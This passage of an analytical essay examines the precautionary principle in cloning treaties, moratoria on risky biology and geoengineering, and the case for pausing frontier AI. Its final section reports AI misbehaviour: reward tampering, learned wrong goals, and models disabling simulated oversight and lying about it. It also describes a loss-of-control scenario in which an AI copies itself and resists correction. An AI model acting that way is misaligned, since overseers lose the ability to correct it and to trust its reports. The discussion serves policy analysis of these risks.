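Delegates also suggested several compromises. One would have banned reproductive cloning permanently and research cloning for at most five years, so that governments could reconsider as the science and public standards changed. Another would have let each state opt in or out of the provisions on research cloning. Mexico wanted a moratorium until a treaty came into force. None attracted enough support, and the committee put off the decision for a year.

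Positions had hardened by 2003. Costa Rica submitted a complete draft treaty against all human cloning in April, and both camps brought back their resolutions that autumn. In November Iran moved to adjourn the debate until 2005 on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, a group of mostly Muslim states. The motion passed 80 to 79, though the Assembly later shortened the delay to one year. In Arsanjani's view, the group had chosen a safe course because it could avoid offending powerful states on either side by insisting that an instrument of this importance needed consensus.

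By the autumn of 2004 more than 60 states were sponsoring a mandate for a total ban and more than 20 a mandate for a limited one. Spain, under a new socialist government, no longer sponsored the total ban, and Germany had stopped sponsoring the limited ban it had helped to propose. McCook reported in *UN proposes cloning compromise* that the legal committee turned to the idea of a non-binding declaration on 19 November.

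The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. France and Germany, which had proposed the treaty, ended on opposite sides. Germany voted for the declaration, as did the United States, while France, Britain, China, Japan and Spain voted against it. Seven more delegations later told the UN that they had meant to vote in favour, but even with them, only 91 of the 191 member states supported the declaration.

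The declaration's central paragraph calls for a ban on every form of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case all human cloning is incompatible with dignity and states should ban all of it. It can also mean "to the extent that", in which case states should ban only the incompatible forms, and each government may decide which those are. The declaration also does not define "human life". A government that permits research cloning can therefore claim to comply, and Britain, which had licensed such research in 2004, continued to allow it.

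### A permanent ground and a temporary one

Spain made the clearest appeal to precaution in the negotiation. In a 2002 memorandum, it called for a total ban "at least until" researchers had tried all the alternatives and cleared up possible doubts about cloning's advisability and safety, "in application of the precautionary principle". This is a strong version of the principle, since the research must stop until the doubts are gone. Spain warned that stem cells from cloned embryos might carry unknown genetic defects and cause cancer in the patients who received them, and argued that research on adult stem cells was safer.

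Spain also argued that wherever there were doubts about whether an action was proper, the precautionary principle must protect the weaker party, in this case the embryo. That doubt is moral rather than scientific, so no laboratory result would settle it. The same memorandum described cloning for any purpose as contrary to human dignity. If that is right, resolving the doubts about safety would change nothing, and the words "at least until" add little.

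The dignity argument against human cloning is that it wrongs a person by making them a copy designed for somebody else's ends. This objection would apply however healthy the child is, so it supports a permanent ban. The safety argument is that the child may be born dead or disabled, which supports a ban only for as long as that danger lasts. Only the safety argument is precautionary in the sense of the Rio Declaration.

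One weakness of appeals to dignity is that people mean different things by the word. In the protocol, the concern is that someone will use the clone as an instrument. Some delegations worried more about parentage and the family, because cloning is asexual. The American bioethicist Leon Kass took widespread repugnance at cloning as a sign that people intuitively recognise a wrong. The British philosopher John Harris complained in 1997 that appeals to dignity were attractive to everyone but far too vague to decide anything. The UN vote gives his complaint some support, because delegations that all invoked dignity could not agree on whether it ruled out research cloning.

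The evidence on safety started with Dolly the sheep, born at the Roslin Institute in Scotland in July 1996. Ian Wilmut and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 1997 that they had fused 277 eggs with udder cells from a six-year-old ewe. Only 29 developed far enough to transfer. The team placed them in 13 ewes, and one gave birth to a live lamb. Nearly all the failures were microscopic embryos that stopped growing, though people often quote the figure of 277 as if it meant 276 dead lambs. The losses later in pregnancy were more alarming for anyone thinking of trying this in women. Across the whole experiment, which also used cells from embryos and a fetus, the ewes lost 62 percent of the fetuses detected by scans around day 50 or later, against an estimated 6 percent after natural mating.

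President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice within days of the announcement. Its report, *Cloning Human Beings*, came out in June 1997 and concluded that it was morally unacceptable "at this time" for anyone to attempt to create a child by this method, mainly because the method was not safe. The commission found that Americans disagreed about the other moral objections and needed more time to discuss them. It therefore recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, an expert body would report on the science and the ethical debate. The commission left research on animals and on cloned human cells outside the ban.

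The US National Academies came to a similar view in *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), with far more evidence. By then scientists had cloned mice, cattle, goats and pigs as well as sheep. In every species most attempts failed, many fetuses died late in pregnancy and newborn clones were often abnormal. The panel called for a legally enforceable ban and a review of the science within five years. It said the ban should be reconsidered only if a new review found cloning likely to be safe and effective and a broad national debate suggested that the question was worth reopening.

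With that much animal data, the safety argument against human cloning was already close to one of prevention rather than precaution. Nobody knew the failure rate in humans, but there was no good reason to expect it to be low.

| Text | Main ground | Duration | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO declaration (1997) | Dignity | No end date | Not binding |
| US bioethics commission (1997) | Safety | Three to five years, then renewal or expiry | Advice that Congress did not enact |
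| Council of Europe protocol (1998) | Dignity | No end date | Binding on states that ratified it |
| US National Academies (2002) | Safety | Review of the science within five years | Advice that Congress did not enact |
| UN declaration (2005) | Dignity and protection of human life | No end date | Not binding |

Some legislatures passed laws with a built-in review. California imposed a five-year moratorium on reproductive cloning in 1997, then made the ban permanent in 2002, before the moratorium ran out. Australia banned both reproductive and research cloning in 2002 and ordered an independent review. After the review reported in 2005, parliament legalised research cloning under licence and kept the ban on reproductive cloning. So a review clause does not always lead to a looser rule, and legislators can relax one part of a rule while keeping another.

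Japan combined the two approaches from the start. Its law of November 2000 made reproductive cloning a crime, and a Japanese delegate told the United Nations that the practice was contrary to respect for human dignity. The accompanying guidelines did not permit creating cloned human embryos "for the time being".

### The objection that precaution stifles discovery

In 1999, two years before France and Germany proposed their treaty, the bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris attacked the precautionary principle in a letter to *Nature*, "Precautionary principle stifles discovery". They defined the principle as a duty to take measures "that prevent the possibility of harm", even where nobody has proved a causal link. Opponents of the principle have cited the letter widely. Spiked's *Taking the debate to Europe* (2004) describes how the pathologist Colin Berry used it to open a discussion on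 safety and scientific inquiry at a science meeting in Stockholm.

They developed the argument in a 2002 article, using genetically modified plants as an example. Uncertainty about these plants was greatest before anyone had made one, because there were theoretical models in which the plants did damage but no data to test the models. A rule that forbids an activity while its effects are uncertain would have applied most strictly then, and it would have prevented the experiments that could have settled the matter. The same would be true of almost any new technology.

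They also argued that a demand for proof of safety is impossible to meet, because nobody can prove that an activity will never cause harm. They thought the principle irrationally gives more weight to evidence of danger than to equally good evidence of safety. They added that delay itself causes harm when a treatment arrives late or not at all.

Much of this depends on Holm and Harris's definition, which is stricter than most official versions. Neither the Rio Declaration nor the Wingspread Statement requires anyone to remove the possibility of harm. Holm and Harris described their version as fairly weak and reasoned that if it failed, all stronger versions must fail too. But it is a strong version, so its failure does not show that weaker versions fail.

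Others answered particular points. The philosopher David Resnik proposed in 2003 that precaution should apply only to threats that are plausible by the usual tests of a scientific hypothesis, such as coherence with existing knowledge. Under that rule, an untested model would seldom be enough to stop research. Douglas Weed, writing on public health in 2004, denied that precaution distorts the weighing of evidence. He argued that experts in his field discount a study when it is weaker than others, and that this can count against precaution as easily as for it. A regulator who wants proof of safety can ask for the level of confidence that scientists normally require of each other, which is demanding but not logically impossible.

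The objection about blocked experiments is the most serious, and it resembles the mining company's complaint about a seabed moratorium. The answer is again to proceed in stages. Researchers can test a modified plant in a laboratory, then in a small field, and only then on farms, because much less is at stake in the early steps. This approach suits cloning well because scientists can learn a great deal from mice, cattle and monkeys without attempting a human birth. The American proposals deliberately did not restrict that work. A ban on reproductive cloning alone therefore blocks little of the research that would show whether cloning is safe.

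Holm and Harris's criticism that precaution slows down science applies more strongly to a ban on research cloning, since that ban stops laboratory work whose results nobody can know beforehand. But the criticism answers only part of the case for the ban. Most governments that wanted the wider ban objected to the destruction of embryos, and slower science is not a reason to drop that objection for people who hold it. A critic who wants to defeat the ban therefore has to argue about the moral status of the embryo.

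### What has happened since

Dozens of countries now prohibit reproductive cloning. Britain passed its law in 2001, within weeks of a High Court ruling that the existing statute did not cover cloned embryos. The health department had assumed in 1998 that it did. France made reproductive cloning a "crime against the human species" in 2004, with up to 30 years in prison. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo. The United States still has no federal ban. The House of Representatives passed bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. The remaining restrictions are state laws, limits on federal funding and the Food and Drug Administration's claim of authority over any attempt.

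Nobody has produced a verified human clone. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never allowed independent scientists to test her DNA. Zavos said in 2009 that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women and that none had a lasting pregnancy. A clone could in principle exist in secret, since the child would look like any other, but there is no good evidence of one.

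For many years biology may have been a bigger obstacle to human cloning than the law. Primates proved much harder to clone than sheep, and the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly were not born until late 2017, in Shanghai. Zhen Liu, Qiang Sun and colleagues reported in *Cell* in 2018 that they had transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells to 21 surrogates and obtained two healthy macaques. They also transferred 181 embryos made from adult cells to 42 surrogates, but only two infants were born and both soon died. The adult result is more relevant to copying a living person. Even with fetal cells, the success rate was about 2.5 percent per transferred embryo, slightly below Dolly's 3.4 percent.

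Researchers in China did better with a rhesus monkey described in *Nature Communications* in 2024. They replaced the part of the cloned embryo that forms the placenta with tissue from an ordinary embryo, transferred 11 embryos to seven surrogates and obtained one animal that was still healthy after more than two years. One survivor is very little evidence of safety, and reviewers applying the tests of 1997 or 2002 today would almost certainly keep the ban. Arguments from safety and from dignity therefore still lead to the same rule. They would lead to different rules only if cloning became about as safe as ordinary fertility treatment.

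A South Korean team claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, but the claims were fraudulent. A group in Oregon finally succeeded in 2013. By then most laboratories had less use for the technique, because Shinya Yamanaka had shown in 2006 that scientists could turn ordinary mouse cells back into something very like embryonic stem cells. Researchers did the same with human cells a year later, without eggs or embryos. This weakened the medical case for research cloning far more than the UN's disputed declaration did.

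The rules partly explain why there are no human clones, but it is hard to say how much. Germany's delegate predicted in 2002 that a treaty would cut off private money for reproductive cloning and deny researchers a safe haven. Countries never agreed on a treaty, but national bans probably had some of the same effect by putting careers, medical licences and funding at risk. But the people who openly defied the consensus seem to have failed for technical reasons, and no clone appeared in the countries without a ban either. Demand was also small, because infertile couples could already use donated eggs or sperm, and no army or large industry stood to gain much from cloned babies.

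The years since 2018 are a better test of restraint because researchers now know that the method can produce healthy primates. No reputable laboratory has announced an attempt in humans. Either fear of prosecution or doctors' unwillingness to put dozens of women through pregnancies that would probably fail could explain this.

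## Moratoria in other sensitive research and their likeness to AI

Reproductive cloning is a weak test of restraint because few people wanted it. Scientists and governments have also halted, or tried to halt, recombinant DNA experiments, gain-of-function virus research, geoengineering and the creation of mirror-image bacteria. Some of this work had much greater potential benefits than cloning, and recombinant DNA soon became the basis of a large industry.

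### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually copied the result, called recombinant DNA, in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria. Scientists at a 1973 conference raised concerns about this and asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider them. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, chaired the committee that replied.

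*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The paper asked researchers to weigh carefully, but not defer, plans to join other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

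The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or might never happen. This is precautionary reasoning, though the letter does not use that word.

The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments judged riskier. Those experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this model in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, as the feared harms did not appear.

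Many scientists protested against the recombinant DNA moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That is probably true of open science, but in the same years the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, whose scientists later used genetic engineering to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics.

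### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017 and since 2025

Gain-of-function experiments make a pathogen more harmful or more easily spread, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011 two teams produced H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers then voluntarily suspended such work for a year. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on 'gain-of-function' studies* reports that the next halt followed safety incidents at federal laboratories.

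On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new federal funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Researchers could still test natural strains, and an agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government asked scientists with other funding to join voluntarily. It expected to finish a new policy in less than a year but took more than three. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). After that, the health department reviewed each proposal to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen before funding it.

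A second halt began on 5 May 2025, one day before stricter rules from 2024 were due to take effect. President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace those rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reports that the order also directed the health department to suspend ongoing experiments until a permanent policy was ready.

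The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body must review borderline projects. The policy counts a danger as "potential" only if experts expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

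The ban does not cover privately funded laboratories, and according to the policy, stopping their research would require a new statute. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the definitions are too broad and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government based the 2026 ban on a judgement that the benefits of this research do not outweigh its risks. Neither the 2014 pause nor the 2026 policy invokes the precautionary principle.

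### Geoengineering since 2010

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere or adding iron to the sea so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide. In May 2010 a scientific advisory body to the Biodiversity Convention urged caution about geoengineering, according to Inter Press Service's *U.N. Body Urges Caution on Synthetic Bacteria, Geoengineering* (2010). That October the convention's parties met in Nagoya, Japan, and adopted a decision that explicitly invokes precaution.

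The decision asks governments to ensure, "in accordance with the precautionary approach", that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks have been properly considered. It exempts small-scale studies in a controlled setting. The halt has no end date, and it is still in place after later meetings reaffirmed it. But the parties only invited governments to consider this guidance, and the United States has never joined the convention.

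People have broken the halt on a small scale. In July 2012 a company working with a Haida village in western Canada put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits, but the news didn't break until October. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. Harvard scientists were more cautious. They planned to release a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon, postponed a test flight in Sweden after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected, and gave up the project in 2024.

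Nobody has tried to cool the planet on a large scale, but the decision may have done little to prevent it. Deployment would cost billions of dollars, and until recently it offered no obvious profit. That may be changing, since Stardust, a company with Israeli and American operations, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles.

### Mirror-image bacteria since 2024

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse all these molecules. Evolution could not produce it step by step, but a laboratory might one day assemble it from synthetic parts.

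In December 2024, 38 scientists called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules and might not respond properly to reversed ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. An escaped strain could therefore spread through soil, water and living hosts, and cause lethal infections in many species. Built-in safeguards would not solve the problem, since a later researcher could remove them fairly easily.

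Most members of the group were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They now recommend that nobody create any mirror organism "unless compelling evidence emerges" that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This is a strong but narrow version of the precautionary principle, although the article never mentions precaution. The group wants to stop research aimed at making mirror bacteria or a few key components, such as a complete mirror genome, but recommends no new restrictions on the mirror molecules that chemists are developing as drugs.

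*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that participants at a 2025 conference at Asilomar signed a similar appeal, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a "precautionary global moratorium". Among the calls and rules on these four kinds of research, only that recommendation and the Nagoya decision clearly appeal to precaution by name. Several American funders have also refused to support work on mirror organisms, although the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million towards synthetic mirror cells in 2019. Ireland's paper still found no sign of a general moratorium in February 2026. The US policy of July 2026 then went some way towards one by including mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding.

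Simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but researchers are less sure that immune systems would fail to detect them. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, thinks laboratories could test whether they would without creating an organism. If so, Holm and Harris's objection about blocked experiments does not apply to this halt.

### The precedents in the 2023 pause letter

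The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They did not mention precaution, but this standard is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that people could keep using existing products and that most AI research could continue.

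In a note, the letter lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as technologies on which society had already "hit pause". Some of these are weaker precedents than others. The American pause on gain-of-function research had ended more than five years before the letter appeared in March 2023. Eugenics is a poor example of precaution, because governments practised it for decades and sterilised tens of thousands of people in the United States alone before giving it up. Germline modification, meaning genetic changes that a child can pass on, is a better precedent. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and by 2025 investors were again funding companies that hope to edit embryos.

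In TIME's 2024 interview *Yoshua Bengio*, the interviewer says that Bengio, one of the most-cited researchers in AI, has used geoengineering as a precedent. Bengio added the example of biological weapons, which he thinks states avoid for fear of harming their own people. That fear did not stop the Soviet Union, which developed them through its Biopreparat program. Asked why the world had not slowed AI in the same way, Bengio replied "I wish I knew" and suggested that people hold inconsistent beliefs when it suits their goals.

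A simpler explanation is that AI companies had more to lose than the scientists who called for a halt in 1974. No leading company paused in 2023, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, announced his own AI company that July. Several of the 1974 scientists would otherwise have done the experiments themselves, but they gave up a few months of work in a field that did not yet have an industry. Herbert Boyer, who signed Berg's letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the halt ended.

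### How AI compares with the restricted fields

The table compares frontier AI with cloning and the four other fields on features that make a halt easier or harder. The entries are rough judgements, and some would have been different in other years.

| Field | Commercial value | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Military use | Warning before irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | Small | Few specialised teams | Low: a clone looks like any other child | None | Good, from animal experiments |
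| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Small, but soon large | Several groups, and soon many | Low | Yes, in secret | Partial, from staged tests |
| Gain-of-function research | Small | Specialised virus laboratories | Low | Possible, but hard to control | Poor if a virus escapes |
| Geoengineering | Small, but growing | Many for small releases, few for large ones | High for large releases | Limited, and a 1976 treaty bans hostile use | Partial: effects of particles fade within a few years |
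| Mirror bacteria | Small | None yet | Low, though suppliers could report key purchases | Possible, but hard to control | Very poor |
| Frontier AI | Very large | A small group of companies and states | High for data centres, low for what they run | Large | Disputed |

AI differs most from the other fields in its commercial and military value. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits in mirror life, and chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror organisms. AI companies, by contrast, have hundreds of millions of customers, and armed forces want AI for intelligence, cyber operations and weapons.

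The benefits of AI are also harder to separate from the danger. A government can ban mirror bacteria and permit mirror molecules, or ban cloned babies and permit cloned cells. In AI, the general ability to plan and act over long periods makes a system valuable as a worker, and might also help make it hard to control. A rule could cover only superintelligence, but developers may not know in advance which training run will produce it.

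The small number of capable actors makes AI look better suited to a moratorium than people often assume. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips and a large supply of electricity, so far fewer organisations can do it than could splice genes in the late 1970s. Inspectors could also find the buildings that house the chips, although they could not tell from outside what the chips were doing. This advantage may not last, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Anyone who steals a finished model can also copy it easily, whereas each attempt at human cloning would need new eggs, surrogates and doctors.

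Mirror life is the case closest to the fear about AI because it might give no warning before control is lost. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a report from the research organisation RAND, which warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. AI systems, however, already exist and fail in small ways that people can study. People disagree about whether these failures would give enough warning of a serious loss of control, because a system that can hide its behaviour might show few of them.

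### Restraint without a world government, or restraint at little cost

Supporters of an AI pause can fairly say that people have held back from powerful technologies without a world government forcing them to. Scientists stopped their own recombinant DNA work in 1974 after reading a letter in a journal, and no human clone has appeared even where cloning is legal. Much of the enforcement came from funders and concern for professional reputation rather than from police. These methods suit fields with few capable actors, as frontier AI still is.

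Sceptics can answer that restraint lasted only where people gave up little. The recombinant DNA halt was voluntary and widely observed, but short. The gain-of-function pause lasted longer, but nearly half the affected projects received exemptions. Geoengineering and mirror life have open-ended restrictions, and neither has a large industry yet. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) make a similar point in favour of acting on mirror life. They argue that action would require little sacrifice, nobody is known to be pursuing mirror bacteria, and creating them might take ten years or more. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and which treaties have limited but never eliminated.

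The sceptics explain the long halts better, and American policy in 2026 fits their account. In July the administration banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and encouraged the whole world to stop. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). The administration was willing to restrict research, but not in a field where it saw a great deal to gain. It accepted a more modest measure that month, when Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

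But how much people think they would lose from a moratorium depends partly on how dangerous they believe the research is. Some biologists saw mirror bacteria as a worthwhile goal until their own analysis persuaded them otherwise. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, applies this reasoning to AI in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by RUSI, a London defence institute. He argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so all governments could in principle agree to prohibit superintelligence.

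His argument works only if governments share his view that nobody could control such a system. A government that thinks its own engineers would succeed still has a reason to go ahead, and so does one that wants the profitable systems just short of superintelligence. Mirror life was an easier case, because the scientists who understood it best agreed on the danger before anyone had built a business on it.

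## Whether AI loss of control meets the conditions for precaution

Unlike the biologists who called for a halt to mirror bacteria, AI researchers disagree about the danger of losing control, and some of the most prominent consider it implausible. This disagreement does not by itself rule out applying the precautionary principle, which exists for dangers that science has not confirmed. But every version of the principle sets conditions that a danger has to meet.

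Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that loss of control meets them. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. If people lost control of superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act by themselves to reach goals, the harm would be extreme and permanent, and could include human extinction.
2. Nobody can determine how likely this is.
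3. The precautionary principle applies to risks of extreme severity and unknown likelihood.

They conclude that the principle "must be applied" to superintelligence and even to human-level AI. They are less definite about what it would require. In one passage, they ask developers to evaluate risks carefully before taking them, which even a weak version of the principle could support. In another, they ask whether people should "first make sure" that their experiments will not endanger humanity, which is a strong version. The premises cannot settle what the principle requires, because they describe the threat and the state of knowledge but not the response.

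Bengio and colleagues support the third premise by citing gain-of-function research and geoengineering as fields where people have already applied the principle. Geoengineering is a fair example, since the Nagoya decision of 2010 refers to the precautionary approach, but gain-of-function research is a poor one. The American government never invoked the principle when it restricted that work, and the 2011 article that Bengio and colleagues cite, by Frida Kuhlau and colleagues in *Bioethics*, proposes a precautionary principle for such research instead of reporting one in force. The premise therefore has to be a claim about how people ought to treat such risks. Some philosophers defend that claim with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

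### Extreme and irreversible harm

The first premise is partly true by definition, because Bengio and colleagues do not count an event as loss of control if people could easily recover from it. The open question is whether an AI system could ever put people in a position from which they could not recover.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to think so. Software can copy itself onto as many computers as it can reach, so switching off one machine might achieve little. Agreements between people or countries usually hold because each side can hurt the other or needs something from it, but a much more capable AI system might not need people at all. They compare such a system to an invasive species, since companies design AI to do the jobs people now do.

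They also describe how an ordinary training method could produce a system that resists correction. Developers often train an agent by giving it a numerical reward for good results. An agent that took over the reward mechanism could give itself the maximum reward indefinitely, and it would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking the mechanism back. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw a model occasionally tamper with its own reward in an artificial test.

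The weakest step in the argument is from a system that resists correction to one that people can never stop. People provide the electricity, spare parts and repairs that data centres need. Bengio and colleagues accept that until robots can do this work, a rogue system would have to act through people by paying, persuading or hacking them. That would give people more chances to notice and respond. The worst outcomes therefore probably depend on further advances, including in robotics, while a very damaging but recoverable loss of control does not.

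### The plausibility threshold

Bengio and colleagues introduce their scenarios by observing that nobody has proved them impossible. This test is much too easy to pass, because nobody can prove most imaginary disasters impossible either.

A better test comes from UNESCO's *Informe del Grupo de Expertos sobre el principio precautorio* (2005), the Spanish edition of a report by the agency's commission on the ethics of science and technology. It calls for action where human activities may lead to morally unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". The commission did not require an estimate of the harm's probability, but it excluded fantasy and crude speculation. A plausible hypothesis must be consistent with established science and should offer a causal mechanism or at least some evidence of a correlation.

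Researchers have demonstrated, on a small scale, parts of a mechanism by which people could lose control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment chaired by Bengio and written by more than 100 experts, describes several of these experiments. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. In another, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators but no better at finding correct answers. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

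In 1854, John Snow had a strong correlation but no mechanism. AI researchers are in nearly the opposite position, because they can explain how loss of control might happen and can show some of the steps in a laboratory, but no loss of control has occurred. Either kind of evidence can make a hypothesis plausible. The AI evidence is a weaker guide to more capable systems, because a game-playing agent missing a coin is little indication of what a superintelligent agent would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether today's behaviour would scale up to loss of control.

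According to the European Environment Agency, precaution is particularly relevant where people know little compared with what they don't know, as with emerging technologies. Frontier AI fits that description well. But ignorance makes it hard to tell bad hypotheses from good ones, so it is not evidence of danger.

On this test, a damaging loss of control that people could eventually reverse is clearly plausible. Human extinction is also plausible, but less clearly, because it requires a longer chain of events, and the later events involve systems that do not exist.

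### Higher stakes and a lower bar

How plausible a loss of control must be to justify precaution may depend on what people stand to lose. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

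Ordinary institutions also set the burden of proof according to which error would be worse. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out not to be having one, because sending home a real case is much worse than keeping a healthy patient overnight. Criminal courts require strong proof before they convict, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

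The more a disaster would cost, the lower the probability needed to justify spending a given amount to prevent it. A measure that costs *C* and would entirely prevent a disaster that costs *L* is worth taking if the probability of the disaster is higher than *C/L*. If the measure costs $1 billion and the disaster would cost $10 billion, the probability must be above 10 percent. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, which is somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year, the probability only has to be above 1 in 100,000.

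Price suggests commercial aviation as a comparison. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He would treat that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. But AI development has no obvious counterpart to a flight. The limit could apply to each training run, each year or the whole enterprise, and these are very different standards. Nobody can currently show that the risk from superintelligence is low enough to meet any of them.

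His other example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated about one in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Price acknowledges that the engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence yet.

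Price's argument is about when to take a risk seriously, which need not mean halting the activity. Research into a danger costs little, so *C* is small and even a very low probability of harm justifies the research. Halting a large industry costs far more, so it requires a correspondingly higher probability. His argument is therefore a strong one against dismissing loss of control, as he thinks *Nature* did, but it supports a moratorium only with further claims about likelihood and cost.

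### Pascal's mugging

In the calculation above, the required probability shrinks towards zero as *L* grows without limit, so any disaster can determine policy if someone describes it as large enough.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But however small a chance he gives it, the mugger can promise a reward so large that the expected gain is worth more than the wallet. A government that reasoned the same way could end up restricting radio broadcasts because someone had warned that they would provoke an alien invasion. It could also reach contradictory conclusions about what to do if a second person claimed that only more broadcasting would prevent the invasion.

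In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answers a version of this charge that refers to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because hell would be infinitely bad. He argues that the probabilities are not tiny, since the median AI researcher in one survey gave extinction-level harm a 5 percent chance. He adds that the argument doesn't need an infinite loss, because many possible outcomes on the way to advanced AI are finite and still unacceptable. Decision theory, he says, usually deals with ordinary probabilities and finite losses like these.

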